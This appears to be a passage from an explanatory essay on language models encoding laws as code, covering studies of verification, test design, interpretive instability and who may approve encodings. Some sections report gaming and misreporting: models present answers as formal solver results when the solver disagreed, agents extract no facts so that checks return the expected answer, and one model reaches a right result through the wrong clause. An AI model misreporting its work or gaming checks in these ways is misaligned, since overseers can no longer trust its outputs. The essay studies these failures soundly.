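Other studies gave models the text of a law or contract instead of official instructions, or had no correct answers to guide repairs. Their results are generally weaker, partly for these reasons and partly because most of the studies used older or smaller models.

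### Code that only a model has checked

If nobody has worked out the correct answers, a model can review the code. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for data protection and AI laws. GPT-5 encoded each provision as a condition for when it applies, a condition for whether someone complies, and any effect on other provisions. A model then scored the encoding from 0 to 5 on criteria such as logic and syntax and suggested corrections. After up to ten rounds, the system kept the highest-scoring version. To judge a case, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered a checklist of questions about the facts, and the code used its answers to identify violations.

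In one case, a South Korean agency gave 170 million facial images to outside companies in June 2020 but didn't publish the details until October 2021. A model answering directly concluded that the agency had complied because the details had been published. The encoded rule required people to be able to check the details at any time, so the checklist included a question about the dates, and the system found a violation.

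Kim and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, which combines the share of real violations the system finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The system scored 90.7 out of 100 on the EU's AI Act, 61.2 on the EU's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and 55.3 on 406 decisions by South Korea's data protection regulator. It found 80 per cent of the violations in the Korean decisions. Together with the F1 score, that implies only about 42 per cent of the violations it reported were ones the regulator had found. The scores cover the whole process, so they don't show whether the code misstated the law or the small model misread the facts.

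More rounds of checking didn't always help. With 14 rounds, F1 was 12.7 points below its best for the GDPR and 16.3 points below its best for the Korean law. Kim and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds made the rules too rigid to fit real cases. Without checking, the code didn't run, so the loop helps produce a working program, but they acknowledge that it doesn't establish that the code preserves the meaning of the law.

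They also compared the method with models' direct answers to questions about US tax law. The method scored 82.7 per cent, while GPT-5 scored 78.8 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini 81.3. Its 1.4-point lead over GPT-5 Mini is smaller than the variation between its runs. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 40.3 per cent by itself. An encoding may therefore be most useful when a strong model writes it once and a cheaper model supplies the facts for each case.

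In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) added human review. One model invented a scenario about a GDPR article, encoded the article and extracted the relevant facts. Four other models scored the scenario, format, logic and law out of 100. A sample went to human reviewers if its average score was above 70. This is a weak filter, because a sample that scored 95 on three criteria and zero on law would average about 71 and pass.

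Four hundred samples passed. Six people selected 120 that seemed clear, sorted them into good and bad cases, and had a legal expert review them. The researchers describe examples of both kinds but don't say how many there were of each, so the study can't provide an error rate. The selection also favoured clear cases, in which mistakes are probably less common.

The mistakes are still informative because they got past four automated checks. In one invented scenario, a manufacturer hires a medical provider to assess its machine operators, then asks for their anxiety scores and medication records for staff planning. The GDPR lets the provider process such data for occupational medicine, but that exception doesn't cover the employer's planning. The encoding treated the assessment and the planning as one activity and allowed both.

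Another encoding made proof of identity a condition of the right to receive a copy of one's data in a reusable format. A company may need to check the requester's identity before sending the data, but the right exists before the check. The program would treat someone whose identity check was incomplete as having no right to her data.

### Reporting a result without running the program

When a language model writes a program and then predicts its result, the prediction may not match what the program does. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. For each clause, a model had to decide whether the clause implied a given statement, contradicted it, or did neither. The models translated the clause and the statement into logical formulas and wrote code for a solver to compare them. The researchers ran the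 solver and also asked each model to work out the result itself from the formulas.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 63.1 per cent of the time when it answered the question directly, and 83 per cent when it wrote formulas and reported their result itself. When the solver ran the formulas, the result was right 74.5 per cent of the time. The other four models also scored higher when they reported the result themselves than when the solver ran the formulas.

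In many cases, a model presented an answer as the outcome of formal reasoning although the solver gave a different one, which Wang and colleagues call "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B, though the latter falls to 28.6 per cent when its unusable code is excluded. The models had apparently relied on their general understanding of the clause, so the accuracy of their answers doesn't mean that the formulas were better than the solver's score suggests. An organisation therefore needs to run an encoding to find out what it does, even if the model's own answer is more often right.

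The solver also scored lower because lawyers can draw conclusions that don't strictly follow from a clause. Suppose a clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer would probably conclude that the recipient can't use it for purposes outside the agreement. Strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. When the researchers relabelled the examples, they moved 89 to "neither" because the clause alone didn't settle the question. Two annotators agreed on only 81 per cent of labels, and most of their disagreements were over whether a statement needed an extra assumption.

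Models sometimes add assumptions that have no basis in the legal text. For example, one clause required the parties to return materials on request within a number of days that the contract left blank. A model's formulas added permissions and duties that would continue after the contract ended. A solver treats these additions as part of the contract. A lawyer has to decide which assumptions are legitimate, and can do so only if the encoding lists them separately.

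### High ratings and missing clauses

Reviewers can also give a model's work high marks while noticing serious problems in it. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B turn 30 Canadian food-safety provisions into Gherkin, a format for software tests that describes a situation, an event and the result that should follow. Programmers still have to connect each step to code before a computer can run the test.

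Ten software students reviewed the 60 specifications, with two students assessing each one. They judged the specification mostly or fully complete in 94.2 per cent of ratings and mostly or fully relevant in 95 per cent. Only 75 per cent of ratings were "fully complete", and "mostly complete" allows for gaps. Of the students' 105 comments, 64 pointed out possible problems. These comments included 25 about omissions and 16 about material with no basis in the law.

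One provision requires inspectors to determine the quantity of a packaged liquid on the assumption that it is at 20°C. The natural reading is that they can measure it at another temperature and adjust the result. The model instead specified a system that shows a warning and does not record any measurement until the liquid reaches 20°C. In another case, the model left out a requirement to put "Imported by" and its French equivalent before a Canadian importer's name.

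The students knew about software testing but weren't chosen for legal expertise, so they may have missed errors that a food lawyer would find. The models are also well over a year old. Still, the contrast between the ratings and the comments is a reason to ask reviewers to list specific defects as well as give a score.

### Which tests catch which errors

The errors in these studies fall into four main classes, and a well-chosen test case can expose each of them.

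| Error | Example | Test case that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted clause | The model leaves out the "Imported by" requirement | An imported food that names a Canadian importer without those words and doesn't show its origin |
| Invented detail | The system refuses to measure a liquid unless it is at 20°C | A liquid at 15°C, with the quantity adjusted by calculation |
| Wrong scope | An exception for occupational medicine also covers the employer | The employer's staff planners ask for an operator's anxiety score |
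| Program that runs but miscalculates | The label for a spouse's date of birth lacks a colon | A couple in Virginia in which one spouse is 70 |

A program can contain any of these errors and still run. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language*, for example, GPT-4, an old model, translated four legal statements into code. Three of the translations ran and looked plausible but encoded the wrong rule. Two imposed duties on the wrong people. In one of these, the comments described the correct result, so a reviewer who relied on them would have approved the code.

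Checking that code is well formed therefore gives little assurance about its meaning. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose a system in which a language model writes legal code and a separate program verifies it. They argue that earlier research has shown that models can do the translation, and cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid Catala code for French tax law 88.8 per cent of the time, but valid code can still misstate the law. Their verifier would also look for conflicts and for cases with no result, and would guarantee that results follow from the encoded rules. It could still accept a heating grant program that omitted the care-home exclusion, because the remaining rules would be consistent and give every applicant an answer.

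Test cases whose answers were worked out independently are the best way to catch miscalculations, especially in parts of the program that nearly everyone uses. A single tax return with a refund would have exposed GPT-5.5's mistake in the refund line. Omissions are harder to catch, since tests generated from the code and round-trip translation can both miss them. To find omissions, someone has to go through the source text and write a test case for each clause.

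Invented details are easier to find with generated tests when the details add a condition to the code. For example, an invented branch for liquids that aren't at 20°C would produce a test in which the system refuses to record a measurement, and a food inspector could see that this was wrong. To find an exception that is too broad in the code, a lawyer should write cases that fall just outside the legal exception, such as a request for the same medical data by a different organisation.

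Models can also produce the expected answer without encoding the rule correctly. In the GDPR study, Nguyen and colleagues saw agents extract no facts from a scenario so that the program would return the expected "false". In Bae's study of Korean company rules, a model's code reached the right answer through the wrong provision. A reviewer can detect this by checking which facts and which clause produced each result, then changing a fact that should alter the outcome.

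## Whether a language model may be given the decision

GPT-6's repaired programs got every test return right, but the US tax authority had already settled what the forms meant. Suppose the council gives an equally capable model its one-sentence heating grant policy. The model chooses a four-week average for "weekly income", writes the program and generates tests, which the program passes. Approval by the head of benefits is now the slowest step, and someone suggests no longer requiring it.

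The argument against doing so has five premises:

1. A source text often allows several tenable readings, and choosing one of them for other people is an exercise of authority.
2. That authority belongs to offices, whose holders have to answer for how they use it.
3. A language model holds no office.
4. A model's reading can change with the wording of the prompt or the version of the model.
5. Automated checks can share the model's error.

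The conclusion is that a model may propose an encoding but may not approve it.

The premises about authority and office are enough to show that existing law does not let a language model approve encodings. A legislature could change the law to allow it, but the premises about unstable readings and shared errors are reasons not to.

### Provisions that leave nothing to choose

A model that encodes a tax rate of 20 per cent isn't choosing between interpretations of the law, so it doesn't need the authority to choose. Heydari and Leowald build on this point with software that would certify the result of what they call bound determinations, such as deadlines and tax computations. For open-textured questions, it would certify only that the argument covers every required step, and people could still dispute the argument's premises.

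They expect fewer open questions over time, and borrow an account of precedent from the philosopher John Horty. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, and that this danger outweighs its recreational use. A motor scooter that poses the same danger must then count as a vehicle too, while a child's tricycle must not. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the next court can decide either way, and its decision will settle later cases.

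This limits the conclusion, because a lawyer doesn't have to consider the meaning of every line of a tax table. But somebody still has to decide which provisions are bound, and even arithmetic can involve a choice, as it did in Italy's electoral law. The software checks the rules only after the model has encoded one reading of the law.

### What it takes to answer for a reading

Councillors can question the head of benefits about the four-week average, a court can overrule her, and the council can dismiss her. A model can also give reasons when asked, but they may not be the reasons for its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) examined how far models' legal verdicts depend on the authorities they cite. In a set of 30 US Supreme Court civil rights cases, the largest model's verdict depended on the cited authority 76.7 per cent of the time, and no smaller model exceeded 70 per cent. In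 the other cases, the citation apparently made no difference.

The largest model had 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so newer ones may do better. Officials also invent reasons after the fact, but a tribunal can cross-examine an official and compare her account with her emails, and she could lose her career if she lied. A model faces no comparable penalty, even if the council stops using it.

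The company that built the model could be accountable for the model's decisions instead. The council would then be leaving the interpretation of its policy to a supplier that residents didn't elect and can't remove.

### How much a model's reading changes

American judges often give a word its ordinary meaning, the sense most speakers would understand. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline claimed on insurance that covered "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots for the word's ordinary meaning and suggested in a separate opinion that courts might find such answers useful.

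In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 138 insurance disputes based on real policies. They put each dispute to 15 models in nine wordings that should all lead to the same result. The wordings included asking whether John was covered, "yes or no", reversing the options to "no or yes", and asking whether the model disagreed that John was covered. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same result under every wording.

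That test is strict, one wording contained a double negative that people also find hard, and most of the models were small. GPT-4 gave the same result in at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 disputes, so it was more consistent than the headline figure suggests. Three models, however, gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

The researchers also compared the models with about 1,300 Americans who had judged the same disputes. With its best wording, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view 83 per cent of the time, but only after the human answers were used to set the cut-off between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 per cent of the time. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4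 strongly favoured covering her, but only 17 per cent of people did.

The problem is partly fixed in newer models. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up in which GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, gave relatively steady answers across different wordings, but those answers still didn't correlate well with people's.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) think critics have overstated the instability. They reanalysed a study by the law professor Jonathan Choi, in which GPT-4.1 answered 2,000 rephrasings of each of five contract disputes. By their calculation, the verdict changed in at most 3 per cent of the rephrasings for two of the disputes, at most 9 per cent for a third, and between 28 and 52 per cent for the other two. They also point out that individual people strayed from the average human answer about as far as the models did.

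The comparison with people is fair, but the two unstable disputes matter most for encoding, because an authorised interpreter is needed mainly for contested wording. On these figures, a council that asked a model about such wording once could easily have got the opposite answer by phrasing the question differently. Someone who wanted a particular answer could also keep rephrasing the question until the model gave it.

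### The best evidence for the models

Arbel and Hoffman also ran their own experiment. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described a situation in which the term would matter, and asked people and language models to predict its content. They could then check each prediction against a correct answer, which studies of legal interpretation usually lack. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. Ordinary people were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59 per cent and the models 88 per cent. The models also varied less than the human readers, and the result broadly held across 119 other contracts.

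The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from knowing how such deals usually work, and a third from the wording of the particular contract. When the parties had agreed to something unusual, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, still higher than any human group's. When they reversed terms elsewhere in a contract, the models were too slow to change their predictions.

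For an encoder, this is good evidence that a model can help find out what a text's drafters meant. It is weaker evidence for statutes, which often depart from common practice on purpose. It can't show how well a model handles a question the drafters never considered, because somebody had written every missing term.

Several other studies compare models' judgements with people's. Eric Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* reports that models predicted how people understand a text about as well as judges did in real cases, but no better. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), models followed ordinary people's intuitions more closely than they followed legal doctrine. That is useful when the law depends on what ordinary people think, but it leads to errors when a statute uses a word in a technical sense.

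In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for quantities such as the number of hours' notice a landlord should give or the number of days the government may detain an immigrant before removal. About half the people gave a reasonable figure, as the models did, and the rest gave an ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but tended to favour the government and companies. They were also closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated people. The paper describes these results as suggestive and calls for more systematic work. Still, a council deciding disputes between itself and its residents would have to check a model for a tendency to favour the government before relying on it.

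### When the checks agree on a mistake

A council could try to make up for a model's mistakes by having other models check its work, but the models can all make the same mistake. This happened with one of Arbel and Hoffman's contracts, for the supply of glass bottles. In a follow-up question about what the manufacturer could charge, the models overwhelmingly chose the same wrong answer, apparently because of a prominent price elsewhere in the contract. A vote among the models would have made that answer look safe.

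Lawyers also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. On the main question about that contract, most of the lawyers who answered wrongly chose the same option, an arrangement that is common in the trade but that these parties hadn't adopted. Human review therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but the lawyers and the models made mistakes on different questions about this contract, which is a reason to use both.

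### Would better models be enough?

Suppose a future model gives the same answer however people phrase the question, and predicts court rulings correctly 99 times out of 100. The premise that a model's readings change would then be false, and shared errors would be rare. A council should certainly consult such a model.

The premises about authority and office would still hold. When the council chose between the four-week average and the latest week, there was no ruling for a model to predict. The average is fairer to people with irregular earnings, while the latest week responds faster when someone loses a job. The council had to decide which mattered more, and greater accuracy doesn't help with a question that has no correct answer yet. Even where a correct answer exists, people are bound by the court's decision and not by a prediction of it.

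Arbel and Hoffman reach a similar conclusion about courts, although their own results favour the models. They would let each side in a contract dispute submit a model's prediction as evidence. Each side would disclose the model, version and prompt so that the other could challenge the prediction. A judge would then weigh the predictions and give reasons. They argue that people accept legal interpretation as legitimate only when it comes from human judgement.

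Better models therefore remove the empirical part of the objection but not the part about authority. Anyone who wants a model to decide needs a different kind of argument, and several exist.

| Objection | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| Private parties can agree to accept a model's reading | Defeats the premise that this authority belongs only to offices |
| A legislature could appoint a model by statute | Defeats the premise that a model holds no office, if the statute is constitutional |
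| Approvers may sign without reading | Limits the conclusion to approval that involves real scrutiny |
| A model could apply a vague rule better than fixed code | Limits the conclusion to decisions that go against someone |
| People can't encode law fast enough | Fails |

### Agreeing to a model, or appointing one

The parties to a contract can decide what it means without holding any office, or they can let someone else decide, as the doctor and the insurer did in *Oxford Health*. Nothing in principle stops them from choosing a model. Arbel and Hoffman propose "choice of model" clauses, in which the parties name a model in advance, and they regard AI arbitrators as less troubling than AI judges, partly because the parties opt in. The owner of a company's travel policy could also announce that a model's reading of "long flight" is final. A court would still intervene where the contract or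 policy affected rights that the parties can't sign away.

The question is harder in public law. A legislature could pass an act making a named model's encoding of the benefit rules official. Legislatures already delegate decisions to ministers and agencies, and even leave some to chance. For example, the United States awards some immigrant visas by lottery, and nobody has to justify which names are drawn.

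Some statutes already let computers make official decisions. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australian social security law lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. The drafters presumably had programs with fixed rules in mind, but neither text obviously excludes a language model.

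A statute can give a model's output legal force, but it can't make the model answerable. Britain and Australia dealt with this by keeping a person responsible. Albania did much the same in September 2025. Its government presented a chatbot called Diella as minister for public procurement, but the president's decree made the prime minister responsible for creating and running it.

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. This is close to the distinction between provisions that leave a choice and those that don't. SPRIND also wants the state, not AI, to decide how the law applies digitally.

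A constitution can limit the legislature's power to let algorithms make decisions. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the French Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law that let officials base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The Council upheld the provision because the law had safeguards, such as a right of appeal in which the administration can't rely on the algorithm alone. It added that the authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the authority can explain to the person affected, intelligibly and in detail, how the algorithm worked in their case. An authority therefore can't base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

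This ruling supports the division between proposing and approving, but it applies only partly to encoding. It doesn't restrict a model that drafts code for officials to approve, because the approved code stays the same until an official changes it. There is more doubt about whether the ruling allows a model to read the statute afresh for each applicant. Such a model might not count as revising its own rules if nobody retrained it, but the authority would struggle to explain in detail how it had reached a particular refusal.

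### Approvers who only sign

Requiring human approval achieves little if the human approves everything. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, or to stop looking for problems that the computer hasn't flagged. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong.

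| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the planted errors.

Something similar seems to have happened in Polish job centres, where from 2014 software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined the help they could get. Staff could change the category, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group. The software may have been right most of the time, but it is hard to believe that a short questionnaire alone was enough to categorise more than 99% of people correctly.

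The evidence is mixed. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments didn't test whether people examined either source's advice carefully. The civil servants had also just lived through a scandal over an algorithm that wrongly accused families of benefit fraud.

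Courts might not require careful examination either. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court considered a telephone subsidy fund whose budget a private company projects every quarter. The projections take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the scheme because the Commission keeps the final say. A legislature could set up the approval of encodings in the same way, so that a model's encoding becomes official unless an official acts within a set period.

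This objection shows that a signature alone isn't enough. The person who signs may also be blamed for a system she had no real means of checking, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The objection doesn't justify letting the model decide, though, since removing a careless approver leaves nobody to catch the error or answer for it.

An approver of encodings has some advantages over a radiologist or a job centre clerk, because she approves each version only once and has days to do it. The council can also test how carefully she reviews. Before showing her the model's results, it can ask her to decide a dozen borderline cases herself. It can also plant a few wrong results among the real ones, such as a refusal for someone with an average income of 299.60, and send the package back for a fuller review if she misses them.

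### Reading the text afresh in each case

Fixed code gives predictable but sometimes absurd answers. For example, the 13-week definition of residential care excludes the stroke patient who is about to return to her flat. A model given the policy and her file would probably classify her as still living there, and it might also allow the memorial truck into the park. An authority that insists on code therefore chooses to get some cases wrong.

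Research on law-following AI gives this objection more weight. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is about AI agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts and could therefore break the law on someone's behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates its proposal that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. The proposal draws on the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent keeps an independent duty to obey the law. Nobody could encode every law that such an AI agent might encounter, so it would have to interpret legal texts as it worked.

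*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers how legal rules and methods of interpretation could guide AI systems, but warns that laws written for people may fit AI badly. An action that is harmless when one person takes it may cause damage when billions of agents do, and it is unclear how to apply concepts such as criminal intent to software. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them government power.

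An agent can obey the law without deciding what the law means for other people. A driver acts on her own reading of a parking sign, and a traffic warden can disagree with her. An agent that refuses to file a false tax return is in the same position. But a model that denies an applicant a heating grant imposes its reading on her, and she goes without the money unless she appeals. Law-following AI therefore doesn't contradict the premise about authority.

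Models may also be less flexible than the objection assumes. Patel and colleagues found that answers varied less across repeated runs and different models than among people, and that models occasionally treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. The researchers had given the models no facts beyond the question and told them not to explain their reasoning, so a full case file might produce more varied answers.

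The objection does justify letting a model do more than write code. The council could have it read the file of everyone the program is about to refuse under the 13-week definition. If the model classified the person as still living at home, the council would pay, and otherwise a caseworker would decide. The council would have to approve this arrangement, make someone responsible for it and check a sample of the payments. The model's mistakes would cost the council some money, but only a caseworker could refuse a grant.

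### Speed and volume

According to Ho and colleagues, the US Code contains about 33 million words, and legislatures keep amending the law. The argument is that if people have to encode and approve all of it, they will never finish, and private firms will meanwhile keep using their own unapproved versions.

Based on the earlier estimates of encoding time, at six characters a word and four seconds a character, encoding the whole Code would take roughly 220,000 hours, or 130 people working for a year. If example cases and testing multiply this by nearly six, as in the estimate for Italy's Criminal Code, the total is about 750 people for a year. That excludes regulations, amendments and the time to settle disputed readings. The project is large, but the federal government could afford it, and much of the Code isn't worth encoding.

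Models can do much of the drafting and testing, so the volume of work is a strong reason to use them as drafters, but it doesn't justify letting them approve the result. The remaining work is largely choosing between readings of the text, and being able to choose faster doesn't give a model any more authority to do so.

US agencies have already tried using models to work faster. In July 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, previewed a plan to scan about 200,000 federal rules with an AI tool and mark half for elimination. A month later it presented SweetREX, a system built on Google's Gemini that looks for regulatory text that no statute requires. Ho and colleagues cite press reports of problems in early trials. An employee at the housing department said that the tool had misread the text and wrongly flagged wording as going beyond the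 statute. At the Transportation Department, which planned to draft regulations with AI, a demonstration produced a notice of a proposed rule without the rule's text.

The housing department's trial is more relevant to encoding because checking a regulation against its statute means interpreting both. An agency that drafts a new rule is instead choosing what the rule should be. The model had no legal authority in either case. Officials still had to adopt or repeal each rule, and a court can strike down their decision if they can't explain it satisfactorily. The reports come from early trials and don't give error rates, so they can't show how well a careful agency would do with a current model.

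The United Arab Emirates has announced a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to connect federal and local laws with court judgments and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In June 2025 it announced that an AI system would join the cabinet in January 2026 as an advisory member.

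The Emirati map of laws, judgments and services would help encoders, who need to know which programs depend on an amended clause. But even under the announced plan, AI suggests changes to the law and people enact them, so the decision stays with an office.
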